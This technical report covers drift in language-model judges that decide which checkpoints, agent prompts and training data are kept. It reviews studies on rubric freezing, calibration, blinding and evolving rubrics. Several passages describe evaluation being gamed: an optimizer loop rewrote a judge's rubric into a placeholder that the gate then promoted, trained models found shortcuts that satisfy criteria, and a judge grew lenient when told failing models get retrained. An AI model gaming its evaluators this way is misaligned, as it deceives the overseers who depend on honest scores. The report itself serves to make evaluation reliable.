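# Reducing drift in the judges that decide which AI models and data are kept

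## How a judge's moving standard changes what is selected

Developers of AI systems produce far more models and data than they keep. A training run saves a series of copies of the model, called checkpoints, and one of them goes on to the next stage. An agent (a language model that works through a task with software tools) may go through dozens of versions of its instructions before one replaces the version in use. Language models also write more training examples for other language models than people could read, and many of the examples are poor. Often, another language model chooses which checkpoints, instructions and examples to keep.

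A *judge* is the language model or person that assigns a score or verdict, using a *rubric* of written criteria and score descriptions. A *gate* is the rule for deciding from the judge's scores whether to keep, train on or discard a candidate, and the *cut-off* is the score a candidate needs to pass. If the judge's standard moves while the gate stays the same, different candidates pass even though their quality has not changed.

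### Gates in use

Choosing a checkpoint is the simplest case. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) chose among up to a dozen checkpoints at each model size to find small models that could rewrite web pages as tables, tutorials, FAQs and mathematical expositions. Every checkpoint rewrote the same 100 documents in all four styles. Two language models, GLM-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.7, then compared rewrites in pairs, each pair in both orders, and the researchers converted the preferences into a win rate against an outside model. Among the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, the winner scored 38.8% and the next two 38.5% and 38.4%. The researchers used the winner to generate the synthetic text for later experiments at that size. A small change in either judge could have put another checkpoint first, though with candidates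 this close, the wrong choice would probably have mattered little.

OpenAI's *Self-Evolving Agents* is a published recipe for deciding whether a new version of an agent replaces the old one. Its agent summarises sections of a drug-manufacturing file. Two short programs check that the summary keeps the chemical names and is about 100 words long, a third grader measures its similarity to the source text, and GPT-4.1 scores it from 0 to 1 against a rubric, with a pass mark of 0.85. When a summary fails, another model rewrites the agent's prompt and the agent tries again. A version that reaches the target replaces the old one and becomes the starting point for the next round. Three passes out of four are enough, so the GPT-4.1 judge decides the result mainly when exactly one of the other graders has failed the summary.

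According to *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), in self-improving agents in general, an optimizer proposes edits and a gate accepts any edit that raises an average validation score.

Filters on training data are the easiest gates to find in published work. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes a small judge model that scores synthetic question-and-answer pairs from 1 to 5, and the pipeline keeps those that score 4 or above. In *LegalOne* (2026), which reports on a family of legal models, a general language model gives each sample several scores out of 10, and any score below 7 removes the sample. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a judge that compared each simulated trajectory (the record of an agent's steps through a task) with a rubric for that task. The developers of Kimi K2, a large Chinese language model, trained only on the trajectories that met the criteria.

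It is harder to find out how much selection depends on which model is the judge, but *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) reports one measurement. Its judge, GLM-5.2, kept 2,871 of 4,413 agent trajectories as training examples. A second model, GPT-6 Sol, received the same inputs and criteria for a random sample of 100 trajectories and made the same decision on 91. The paper presents this agreement as reassuring, and for a rough filter it may be. At the same rate across the whole set, though, the two models would disagree on about 400 trajectories. The comparison covers two judges at a single point in time, so it measures sensitivity to the choice of judge, not change over time.

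### Severity, bias and noise

A simple model separates the ways in which a judge can go wrong. Write the score that candidate $i$ receives at time $t$ as

$$x_{it} = q_i - s_t + e_{it}$$

where $q_i$ is the candidate's quality on the intended standard, $s_t$ is the judge's *severity* at that time, and $e_{it}$ is *noise*. Severity is the average distance between the judge's scores and the reference standard. It is positive for a strict judge and negative for a lenient one. Noise is whatever differs from one scoring to the next when the same judge reads the same item again, and it averages zero.

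A judge has a fixed *bias* when $s_t$ is constant but not zero. For example, it may always score work half a point too high. A team that knows this can raise the cut-off by half a point. Even if the team doesn't know, it still holds spring and autumn candidates to the same standard. *Drift* means that $s_t$ changes over time, so the verdict on work of the same quality changes too.

Noise, bias and drift can each be measured with a different check. If a judge scores one answer twice in an afternoon and the scores differ, the difference is noise. Bias is the average gap between the judge's scores and trusted human scores over many items. If a team repeats this comparison on the same items six months later, any change in the gap beyond what noise would produce is drift. Averaging several of a judge's scores from the same week reduces noise but not drift, because they all contain the same $s_t$.

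Li notes in *Who Drifted* (2026) that work on the reliability of language-model judges has mostly treated their errors as a fixed distortion to correct. A method that removes a fixed bias or averages away noise may do nothing to correct a standard that changes over time.

### Where drift comes from

The most obvious source of a moving standard is a new judge. A team may switch to a newer model or edit the scoring prompt, but the judge can also change without the team knowing. Most judges run on a provider's servers, and Li points out that the provider can change the model there without announcing it. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) describes the resulting ambiguity, in which the score changes while the responses stay the same. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) reports a shift large enough to matter, about a third of a standard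 deviation between two adjacent releases of the same model.

A judge's interpretation of a rubric can also change while the wording stays the same. OpenAI's rubric for the summarising agent describes everything from 0.75 to 0.99 as excellent work with trivial omissions or very minor rewording, and the pass mark of 0.85 falls inside that band. The rubric doesn't define the difference between 0.84 and 0.86, so two judges could follow it faithfully and still disagree on whether the same summary passes. A single judge could also reach different verdicts on that summary if its interpretation shifted over time.

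People also serve as judges. The Kimi K2 team used both language models and humans to filter its fine-tuning data, and OpenAI's recipe includes a manual option in which developers stop revising a prompt once more than 80% of its outputs get positive feedback. A reviewer who has just read two hundred weak summaries may rate an average one more generously than they would have at the start.

A judge's standard can also shift when the judge is told how its scores will be used. Suppose an engineer adds a line to the judge's prompt explaining that any model scoring below the pass mark will be retrained. If that line leads the judge to give the same work higher scores under the same criteria, the judge has become more lenient, and the engineer may never realize that the line was the cause.

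Finally, the candidates themselves can change under a fixed judge. The equation above gives the judge a single severity for everything, which is too simple: a judge may be harsh on one sort of work and easy on another. If $p_k$ is the share of candidates of type $k$, and $s_k$ the severity that type meets, the average severity is

$$\bar{s}_t = \sum_k p_{k,t}\, s_{k,t}$$

A new judge model changes the $s_k$, and a new mix of candidates changes the $p_k$. Either change moves the average. If a judge scores short answers correctly but long answers half a point too high, its average error is 0.1 points when long answers make up a fifth of the pool and 0.4 points when they make up four fifths, even though the judge is the same. New candidates may also contain kinds of mistakes that the judge has not scored before. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) reports that fixed judges err differently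 on different versions of coding and customer-service agents.

Authors use the phrase "judge drift" for both situations. Li uses it for a change in the judge's own behaviour, caused by a version update or a new scoring prompt. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, use it for a fixed judge's loss of agreement with the intended human policy as the stream of cases changes. They also count changes in the policy itself. For example, a company may decide that chatbots should be more careful with personal details, while the judge still applies the old rule. Both usages fit under drift in the broad sense, since in each the judge's verdicts become less closely tied to quality over time. But a check suited to one can miss the other. Li's detector has the judge repeatedly re-score a fixed collection of items with human scores. It is designed to react only when the judge changes, so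 it would not detect the kind of drift that Kleinkop and colleagues study.

Developers sometimes change a judge's standard deliberately. During Kimi K2's reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs, the model judged its own answers on tasks without a checkable solution. The developers kept updating this judge with results from tasks that do have one, so that its standards would change as the model improved. Such a change is a correction if it brings the verdicts closer to the intended standard, and damage otherwise, but the judge's scores alone are not enough to tell which has happened.

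### What a shift does at a fixed cut-off

Suppose judges score without noise and the quality of candidates follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation (SD) 1. A developer using an unbiased judge sets the cut-off at 0.524, which passes the best 30%. The developer then switches to a judge that is 0.33 SD more lenient, the shift that Zhang and Yang measured on a pool of research proposals when version 3.6 of the Qwen model replaced version 3.5. Every score rises by 0.33, so any candidate with a true quality above 0.524 − 0.33 = 0.194 now passes, which is 42% of the pool. If the new judge were instead 0.45 SD stricter (an invented figure), a candidate would need a true quality of 0.974, and 16.5% would pass.

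With 10,000 candidates, the original judge keeps 3,000, the lenient one about 4,230 and the strict one about 1,650. Stricter gates feel the same shift more, in proportion:

| Share the original judge passes | Judge 0.33 SD more lenient | Judge 0.45 SD stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 42% | 16.5% |
| 10% | 17% | 4.2% |
| 1% | 2.3% | 0.3% |

A filter set to keep the top 1% of its input keeps more than twice as much under the lenient judge and nearly three quarters less under the strict one.

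This can be hard to see in the recorded scores. Under the original judge, the average true quality of the kept candidates is 1.16 SD above the pool's mean. Under the lenient judge, it drops to 0.93 because the additional candidates are all mediocre. But the recorded average rises from 1.16 to 1.26, since every kept candidate's score includes the 0.33 bonus. A developer reading the log would see more data passing with higher scores, just as they would if the data had really improved. Under the strict judge, the true average rises to 1.50 while the recorded average falls to 1.05.

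A small change in a judge's standard has a larger effect when a sample must pass several conditions. *LegalOne* discards a sample if any one of its scores falls below 7. If a rule like this used five scores, and 90% of samples passed each one independently, about 59% would pass all five. If the judge became slightly stricter, so that 85% passed each score, about 44% would pass all five. Real sub-scores tend to rise and fall together, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

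### Keeping the best 30% instead

A developer can avoid much of this by keeping a fixed share or number of candidates (top-k selection) instead of using a fixed cut-off. One of the comparison methods in *Quality, Not Just Outcome* (2026) does this. GPT-4o rates coding-agent trajectories from 1 to 5 on four dimensions, including planning, grounding and efficiency, and the 1,024 with the highest averages, out of 38,382 eligible, become the training set. If the judge becomes 0.33 SD more lenient toward every trajectory, the same 1,024 are selected, because subtracting the same $s_t$ from every score doesn't change their order. Paired comparisons such as those of Roberts and colleagues are also unaffected by such a shift, because any amount the judge adds to both rewrites cancels.

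The protection requires one judge for the entire pool. If a judge is updated after half of the candidates have been scored and becomes 0.33 SD more lenient, keeping the top 30% overall will select about 24% of the early half and 36% of the late half, even though the halves are equally good. The remedy is to score everything again. *Quality, Not Just Outcome* puts the price of one pass at roughly $2,750 for the eligible pool and $18,600 for all 258,134 trajectories, so a team may be tempted to keep the old scores.

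Top-k selection also lacks the minimum standard that a fixed cut-off sets. It keeps 30% of every batch, even if all the candidates get worse, so it is a poor rule for deciding whether a new agent is good enough to release.

Adjusting the old scores also doesn't help when the judge changes the order of the candidates. Zhang and Yang explain why with a model in which a judge rates each candidate on several criteria, weights the ratings and adds them up. Changing the constant that the judge adds to every total moves all candidates together, but changing the weights can change their order. For example, suppose one research proposal rates 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty, and another rates 5 and 8. A judge that puts 70% of the weight on soundness and the rest on novelty scores them 6.8 and 5.9. If it puts 40% on soundness instead, the scores become 5.6 and 6.8. No adjustment to the old totals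 can recover the new order, because two proposals with the same old total may have different new ones.

In practice, a judge's ranking of candidates can change along with its mean score. In the Qwen replacement, which Zhang and Yang class as mainly a uniform shift, 37% of the top-30% set still changed, although part of that turnover must be noise because each judge scored each proposal in that pool only once. A judge can also lose the ability to tell candidates apart. If nearly all candidates receive the same score, a top-k rule still selects 30% of them, but the selection then depends on how the software breaks ties.

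### When selection repeats

So far we have assumed that the judge makes only one pass. Most of the pipelines above run in rounds or feed a model that will take part in later rounds, so errors can compound.

Choosing the highest score favours candidates that the judge has overrated. Suppose the true effects of an optimizer's edits and the judge's errors about them are independent and vary by equal amounts around zero. On average, half of the winning edit's apparent gain is then error. (In general, the share is $\sigma_e^2/(\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2)$, where $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance of the error and $\sigma_q^2$ that of the true effect.) If the error is random noise, scoring the edit again can reveal it. If the judge is consistently lenient toward something, such as confident prose, the next round starts with confident prose and can add more. Retries make the problem worse, because a prompt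 that should fail but has a 20% chance of passing each attempt has an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes loops that rewrote prompts for contract analysis, compliance review and code-quality assessment over several months, and concludes that "the loop does not average evaluator error away, it ascends it." In one early prototype, an optimizer kept rewriting a judge's own prompt to bring its 1-to-5 ratings of code closer to expert ratings. At some point it proposed replacing the whole rubric with a placeholder. Without criteria, the judge returned prose that the software could not parse, and the software silently recorded a 3 for everything. A constant 3 happened to be closer to the human average than the old judge's scattered 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the gate promoted the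 placeholder.

That flaw was in the scoring software from the start, so the episode isn't a case of drift. A field report on test suites of 9 to 100 cases can't establish how common such failures are. The episode does show how easily a search finds a gap between the measured score and the intended one. The loop also produced a changed judge, which any later selection would have used.

Drift affects these loops when they compare old and new versions. Wahi's later system keeps an edit only if the measured pass rate afterwards is at least as high as before, $R(S \oplus p) \ge R(S)$, where $S$ is the current prompt and $p$ the edit. The rule is sound as long as the same judge scores both versions. But a team might reuse the current version's stored score and have a newly updated judge score only the edited version. If the update made the judge 0.33 SD more lenient, an edit that makes the agent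 0.3 SD worse would pass, and the next edit would only have to do as well as the worse agent. Another lenient update would let quality fall again. If an update made the judge stricter, the rule would reject real improvements smaller than the shift.

With training data, the judge's preferences pass into the model. Zeng, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*, treat selection as a reweighting of the pool: a rejected example gets weight zero, and the kept ones share the total. If $a_i$ records some trait of example $i$, such as its length or whether it refuses the request, the average trait in the training data becomes

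$$\mu(S) = \mu(P) + \sum_i \left(w_i - \tfrac{1}{N}\right) a_i$$

where $\mu(P)$ is the average over the pool of $N$ examples and $w_i$ is the weight of example $i$. The extra term vanishes only if the weights are unrelated to the trait. To see what this does to a model, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on subsets of about 300,000 instruction-and-response pairs. They chose the subsets at random, by the model's own prediction error, by a quality score or for diversity, always under the same budget. Models that they could not tell apart on task accuracy differed sharply in how often they refused, how long their answers ran and how readily they agreed with the user.

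The comparison is between different selection rules, each held constant, rather than between earlier and later states of one judge. But a judge that reweights its criteria between two batches in effect applies a different selection rule to the second, so the resulting model's traits should change too. Zeng and colleagues expect the effect to be strongest when the budget is a small fraction of the pool, which is also where the pass rate in the table above changes most in proportion. If the resulting model then writes the next batch of candidates or serves as the next judge, the altered preference carries into the following round.

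## Fixing the rubric

One way to keep a judge's standard constant is to settle the rubric's wording and then not change it. This takes discipline, because editing a judge's prompt feels routine. In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, a workshop paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, Zhu had the same judge score the same model outputs under successive versions of its prompt. ChatGPT, judging eight outputs from Gemini, gave them an average of 0 out of 10 under the first version, 8 under the second and 10 under the third. It treated all eight as violations of the required format under the first version and none under the other two. A team that had switched from the first version to a later one between two batches would have concluded that Gemini had improved greatly.

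Eight outputs are too few to tell how large such effects usually are. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) reports a smaller effect in more recent models. Guo had the models rate 24 ICLR 2027 submissions on a four-point scale and counted a 3 or 4 as an acceptance. One sentence in the prompt told the model that most submissions are not accepted and that it should neither inflate nor deflate its scores. Deleting that sentence raised the share of papers accepted in all four models Guo tried it on, by 8 to 21 percentage points.

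### Writing a rubric that can be held fixed

Freezing the rubric's wording helps only if that wording leaves the judge little room for interpretation. In their survey of rubrics for language models, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) call for criteria that are explicit, organised, verifiable and separable into independent units.

The first fix is to judge each criterion separately. A question such as "Is this a good summary?" combines accuracy, coverage and style in one verdict, and a judge may weigh them differently after an update. *Autorubric*, an open-source tool by Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), sends each criterion to the judge in its own call, so that good style is less likely to raise the accuracy score. It also requires a short reason for every verdict and lets the judge answer that it cannot assess a criterion instead of guessing.

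Splitting a rubric into sub-criteria lets a team see which one caused a verdict and repair it without changing the rest, but it doesn't by itself make judges agree. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) gave five judges existing rubrics as lists of sub-criteria, and agreement fell slightly on news summaries and on medical conversations.

Each criterion also needs a description of every score level. Judges make mistakes most easily on graded scales. In one of Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference label 87% of the time on a yes-or-no criterion, factual accuracy, but only 38% to 58% of the time on four graded ones. Its graded scores were usually within one level of the reference, but a one-level error changes a gate's decision if the cut-off falls between the two levels. The pass mark in OpenAI's recipe falls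 in the middle of a band, and the rubric would be easier to hold fixed if it described in words what separates a summary that passes from one that fails.

Worked examples can help define the score levels, but the effect depends on the judge. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) added context and three scored examples to a school-essay rubric that already asked about each criterion separately. With GPT-4o as the judge, agreement with human markers rose on all five criteria for the first set of essays, with the rank correlation for organisation rising from 0.50 to 0.54. With Llama 3.1, the same additions lowered agreement on three of the five, including organisation, which fell from 0.55 to 0.53.

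The rubric should also specify what evidence a verdict requires, such as a sentence quoted from the candidate's text. Anyone who doubts the verdict can then check that evidence.

Once the text is settled, the team gives it a version number and stores a hash with every score. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file, and changing even a comma produces a different one. People can use the version number to identify the rubric and the hash to check whether anybody has changed it since. Ideally the hash covers everything the judge reads, plus the model's name and settings. Han and Kim did something close to this, sealing their rubrics, judge settings, sample and order of submission in one hashed file before the evaluation began. Text outside the rubric can matter a good deal. When Guo kept the review form the same but cut the standing instructions of the software that ran the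 Claude models to a single line, the share of papers Claude Opus 4.6 accepted fell from 82% to 57%. Claude Opus 5.5 gave every paper the same rating as before.

### RULERS step by step

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) combines these elements in a procedure called RULERS, which does not change the judge model.

In the first stage, a language model compiles a human-written rubric into a "bundle": the traits to score, a checklist, descriptions of the score levels and rules about evidence. One test task uses school essays that people scored from 1 to 6. The official rubric describes the scores in general paragraphs. An essay that earns a 4, for example, demonstrates "adequate mastery". The bundle turns these paragraphs into four traits and 20 checklist items, such as "States a clear position responding to the prompt". The software then saves the bundle, computes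 its hash and uses the same bundle for every essay.

Locking the rubric matters because compiling it gives different results each time. Hong and colleagues compiled each rubric three times with GPT-4o. For a rubric on summaries, every run produced 20 items, but the number of items that called for a quoted sentence averaged 11.7, with a standard deviation of 7.2. A team that recompiled the rubric for each batch would apply a somewhat different one each time.

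In the second stage, the judge reads the bundle and the essay, which the software has split into numbered sentences and paragraphs. It scores each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and cites its evidence. One pupil's essay urged readers to join the Seagoing Cowboys, a programme that sent volunteers overseas to help people after the Second World War. It earned a 2 for a clear position, with the quotation "I think that you should defineatly join the Saegoing Cowboys", and a 1 for grammar and spelling, with "oppurtunity of a lifetime". The software checks that each quotation appears in the cited sentence. This catches invented quotations, but a real one may still fail to support the score. For qualities that no single sentence can show, such as overall flow, the judge writes a brief diagnosis with supporting excerpts. If it can't do that, it can lower its confidence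 or ask for human review.

The software then turns the decisions into a score for each trait. If trait $k$ has the set of items $C_k$, and $d_j$ is the decision on item $j$, the fraction of available points is

$$\mu_k = \frac{\sum_{j \in C_k} d_j}{2\,|C_k|}$$

Five items with decisions 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0 give $\mu_k = 0.6$, which is a 4 on a scale from 1 to 6.

A judge can apply a checklist consistently and still be stricter than people. The third stage, *calibration*, therefore fits a map from the judge's scores to a reference scale, using items whose reference scores are known. Hong and colleagues use 200 human-scored items per task. A regression first predicts the human score from the trait scores, the length of the text and a few indicators such as the judge's confidence. A second step matches the distribution of predictions to the distribution of human scores, so an essay whose prediction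 exceeds 80% of those in the calibration set receives the human score at the 80th percentile. Both maps then stay fixed. The Seagoing Cowboys essay had trait scores of 4, 4, 3 and 3 and received a final score of 4, the same as its human score.

### How well the scores match people's

Hong and colleagues measure success by *quadratic weighted kappa*, a standard statistic for automated essay marking:

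$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(U-L)^2}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the number of items that the judge scored $i$ and people scored $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the number expected if the two sets of scores were unrelated but each kept its own distribution. $L$ and $U$ are the lowest and highest scores on the scale. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Because the weights are quadratic, a three-point miss counts nine times as much as a one-point miss.

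Kappa penalises severity as well as bad ranking. Human scores for the school essays have a standard deviation of about 1. A judge that ranked every essay as people did, but scored each one a point too low, would have an average squared error of 1, compared with about 3 if its scores were unrelated to theirs. Its kappa would be only about 0.67 (ignoring the ends of the scale). Calibration can therefore raise kappa a lot without making a judge any better at telling good work from bad.

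The comparison covers RULERS and four other methods on four tasks. One method prompts directly for an overall score, a second scores each trait separately, a third (AutoScore) extracts the relevant parts of the text before scoring, and a fourth (CheckEval) turns the criteria into checklist questions. The table gives the kappa for RULERS, with the best kappa among the other methods in brackets.

| Task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
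|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays (ASAP 2.0) | 0.71 (0.56) | 0.71 (0.49) | 0.68 (0.42) | 0.72 (0.49) |
| Summaries (SummHF) | 0.40 (0.33) | 0.42 (0.34) | 0.21 (0.26) | 0.45 (0.46) |
| Essays by learners of English (DREsS) | 0.53 (0.29) | 0.54 (0.32) | 0.56 (0.25) | 0.54 (0.37) |
| Text written from structured data (WebNLG) | 0.61 (0.57) | 0.63 (0.62) | 0.59 (0.52) | 0.65 (0.65) |

RULERS comes first in 14 of the 16 cells, by wide margins on the two essay tasks and by tiny margins in two of the WebNLG cells. It loses to CheckEval on summaries with both Llama judges. Hong and colleagues suggest that these models may follow the structured checklist less reliably on that task. All four judges date from 2024, so the table is weak evidence about how much a current model would gain. The procedure also uses more than three times as many tokens per school essay as asking for a score directly.

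The comparison in the table isn't quite fair, because only RULERS was calibrated on 200 human-scored items. Hong and colleagues therefore gave the other methods the same calibration. They also removed parts of RULERS one at a time. The results below are all for GPT-4o-mini.

| Task | Direct score | Direct score, calibrated | RULERS | Without locking | Without quotations | Without distribution matching |
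|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Summaries | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Learners' essays | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Structured data | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

Calibration alone closes about a third of the gap between direct scoring and RULERS on the essay tasks, and just over half on the other two. The rest of the gap can't all be credited to the rubric, because the calibration in RULERS uses several inputs, including text length, while the calibration of the other methods uses only their final score. Longer school essays tend to get higher marks, so length alone may explain some of the advantage.

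Locking itself contributes little to agreement. Without it, the judge interprets the raw rubric afresh for each text, and kappa falls by 0.02 to 0.07 across the four tasks. The consistent direction is some evidence that locking helps, but no fall exceeds about 1.3 standard errors if we treat the results with and without locking as independent. Removing the distribution matching lowers kappa more than removing locking does on three of the four tasks, and by about the same amount on summaries.

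The main reason to lock a rubric, though, is stability rather than agreement with people. In the closest test of stability, Hong and colleagues reversed the order of the rubric or paraphrased it while keeping its meaning. Agreement with human scores (kappa) stayed fairly steady for RULERS, while it shifted more for methods that read the raw rubric more directly. This is encouraging but incomplete, since a judge can agree equally well with people overall under two wordings and still pass different essays. The scores had also been calibrated, which can hide a change in severity. The experiment compares wordings at one time, so it doesn't measure drift over months.

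### A judge may not follow the rubric

A fixed rubric keeps the standard constant only if the judge uses it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test of this on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The researchers reversed the meaning of the criterion and left the conversation and the response unchanged, so the verdict should have flipped every time. It flipped in 16.8% of cases with Gemma and 32.2% with Llama, two families of open models. Some of the failures may come from clumsy reversals, because a small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria. Even so, the judges seem to have relied heavily on a general impression of the response. If the next update changes the judge's general impressions, freezing the criteria will do little to keep its verdicts from changing.

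Guo's experiment suggests the same. In one variant, the prompt told the judge that about 30% of submissions are accepted and that roughly the top 30% should get a 3 or 4. Claude Opus 4.6 then accepted 92% of the papers and Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. Each model saw one paper at a time, so neither could have checked its own acceptance rate. Across all the changes to the prompt and the software, no model's rate moved by more than 25 percentage points, while the two Opus versions stayed between 43 and 79 points apart. Keeping the wording fixed is worthwhile, but a new judge model needs its own tests and probably a new calibration.

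### Criteria that change during grading

The main objection to freezing a rubric is that people often don't know what they want until they have seen results. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners build automatic checks for a language model that picked out well-known people and things from tweets. The participants used EvalGen, which suggests criteria, has the user mark outputs as good or bad, and selects the checks that best match those marks. Shankar and colleagues noticed that people needed criteria to grade outputs but changed their criteria as a result of grading, and called this *criteria drift*.

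Some participants wanted to add a criterion after seeing a kind of bad output they hadn't thought of. Others reinterpreted a criterion they already had. Two of them began with the rule that every extracted item must be a proper noun, and failed any output that broke it. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. An output with two proper nouns out of three would have failed at the start of the session and passed at the end. This is drift as this report defines it, with a person as the judge.

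Keeping the first version fixed would have been consistent but wrong by the participants' own standards. One participant twice gave an output a bad mark only to stay consistent with earlier marks, without believing the output was bad. RULERS has the same weakness. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that if the source rubric is vague or misses something important, the locked bundle may preserve the fault.

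The study was small, and its sessions lasted about an hour, with one task for nearly everyone. It shows that criteria change in the first few dozen outputs, but not whether they keep changing after a few hundred. If most of the change comes early, the remedy is to grade a good number of outputs before writing the rubric. The two participants who graded first found this useful, and another said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before starting. *RubricCraft* (2026) proposes an automated version that derives criteria from the differences between several attempts at the same task.

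### Revising between rounds

Early grading won't catch every flaw, so a team also needs a way to correct a frozen rubric. The team can collect complaints during a selection round but change nothing until the round ends. The revised rubric then gets a new version number and hash, and the same judge scores the same sample of candidates under both versions.

Suppose the sample has $n$ candidates, of which $b$ pass only under the new version and $c$ pass only under the old one. The pass rate changes by $(b-c)/n$, with a standard error of about

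$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

If 14 of 200 candidates pass only under the new version and 8 only under the old, the pass rate has risen by 3 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.3. The true change could plausibly be between a fall of 2 points and a rise of 8, and the team would need about 800 candidates to halve that uncertainty. The 22 changed verdicts matter as well as the net change of 6, because they show how much the selection differs. Some of the 22 will be noise, and the team can estimate how many by scoring the sample twice under the old version.

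Scores from the two versions should then be kept separate, since Zhu recommends never pooling results across versions of a judge. An agent's stored score from the old version is not a valid baseline for a replacement scored under the new one.

The shared sample shows how far the standard has moved, but people have to judge whether it moved in the right direction. Agreement among judges is a poor substitute, because a clearer rubric can lead them to share a reading that human experts don't hold. Han and Kim had a language model rewrite the rubric clauses on which five judges from three companies disagreed most, without showing it any human scores. On news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha (where 1 is perfect agreement), but agreement with human experts did not detectably change (−0.007, 95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). On medical conversations and general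 chat, neither kind of agreement met the standard for improvement that Han and Kim had set in advance. As a control, they made the same kind of edits to clauses chosen at random from the rest. Those edits did much less to improve agreement among the judges, yet agreement with people was slightly higher than after the targeted edits on all three datasets, though the differences may be due to chance.

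A team should also draw the sample from the candidates that the gate handles, including the less common kinds. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026) reports that a rubric edit can shift a judge's preferences on one kind of task while the judge's results on the benchmark used to check the edit look stable.

### Rubrics that evolve with the model

The case against a fixed rubric is strongest in reinforcement learning, where a model writes several answers to a prompt, a judge scores them, and training shifts the model toward the higher-scoring ones. Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *EvoRubrics* that a fixed rubric becomes less useful as the model improves. More of its answers meet every criterion, so the scores differ less and the model has less to learn from. The model may also find shortcuts that satisfy the criteria without improving the answer.

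*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) quantifies the first problem using the variance of a yes-or-no criterion's verdicts. If a share $v$ of the answers meets the criterion, the variance is $v(1-v)$, which is 0.25 when half of the answers pass and zero when all of them do. In the DynamicRubric method, one model writes new criteria for each set of answers and earns a reward when they split the set. Swapping every yes and no leaves this reward unchanged, so the model could earn just as much with a criterion that passes the worse answers and fails the better ones. The model therefore earns a second reward when its criteria correctly order a separate list of answers whose ranking is already known.

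Both methods beat fixed rubrics as training signals. With DynamicRubric, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model reached a win rate of 67.1% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction-following, compared with 58.5% after training on fixed criteria from a far larger model. In *EvoRubrics*, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 20.8 on the hard part of HealthBench after training on evolving criteria and 15.8 after training on the physicians' fixed ones. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the scores were 23.0 and 20.5. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and not all of the gain came from evolution, because a criteria writer that they froze at the start also beat the physicians' rubric, though it did worse than one that kept learning.

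These results don't carry over to gates. A training reward only has to rank answers to the same prompt at the same moment, while a gate compares candidates from different months against one cut-off. If the criteria get harder as the model improves, a score of 0.7 in June is not equivalent to 0.7 in December, and a better checkpoint can easily score lower than its predecessor. On HealthBench, Ding and colleagues evaluated their model with the benchmark's own fixed criteria and the same judge model throughout. They did not use their evolving criteria to show that the model had improved.

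An evolving rubric can also drift. When Ding and colleagues removed the physicians' criteria used as a reference, the 4-billion-parameter model still did well on HealthBench, scoring 18.9. But on a second medical benchmark it scored 11.3, compared with 16.4 for the version that kept the reference, and it fully satisfied 34% of the instructions in a general test, compared with 54%. The rubric's criteria had drifted toward safety, a prominent concern in the medical training data.

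As a compromise, Chen and colleagues suggest a stable core of criteria with adjustable items around it. A team could use only the core to decide which checkpoints pass and use the adjustable items for training. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead proposes that, before training begins, developers look for defective answers the rubric fails to catch and repair the rubric, then use it unchanged until training ends.

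## Hiding the model's identity and the stakes from the judge

Even with a frozen rubric, a judge is often given more than the criteria and the work. Its prompt may also contain the candidate's name, last month's score or a remark about what happens to models that fail. These details may change the score even though they don't affect the quality of the work. *Blinding* means withholding them from the judge.

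Most of the studies below compare prompts or judges at one point in time, so they measure fixed biases rather than drift. A fixed bias turns into drift when the judge sees the information that triggers it while scoring this month's candidates but didn't see it while scoring last month's.

### What to withhold and how

A team can hide from the judge the candidate's name and developer, whether it is the version already in use, its earlier scores, the cut-off, and what happens if it fails.

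Model names turn up in file names, log headers and tool output, and the first line of a model's response may include its name. A script can replace each name with a random code and keep the key where the judge can't read it. The same script should shuffle the order of the candidates for every item, since position can also affect a verdict. The judge should receive the current version and its challenger in one shuffled batch and in the same format, and a second draft should look just like a first one.

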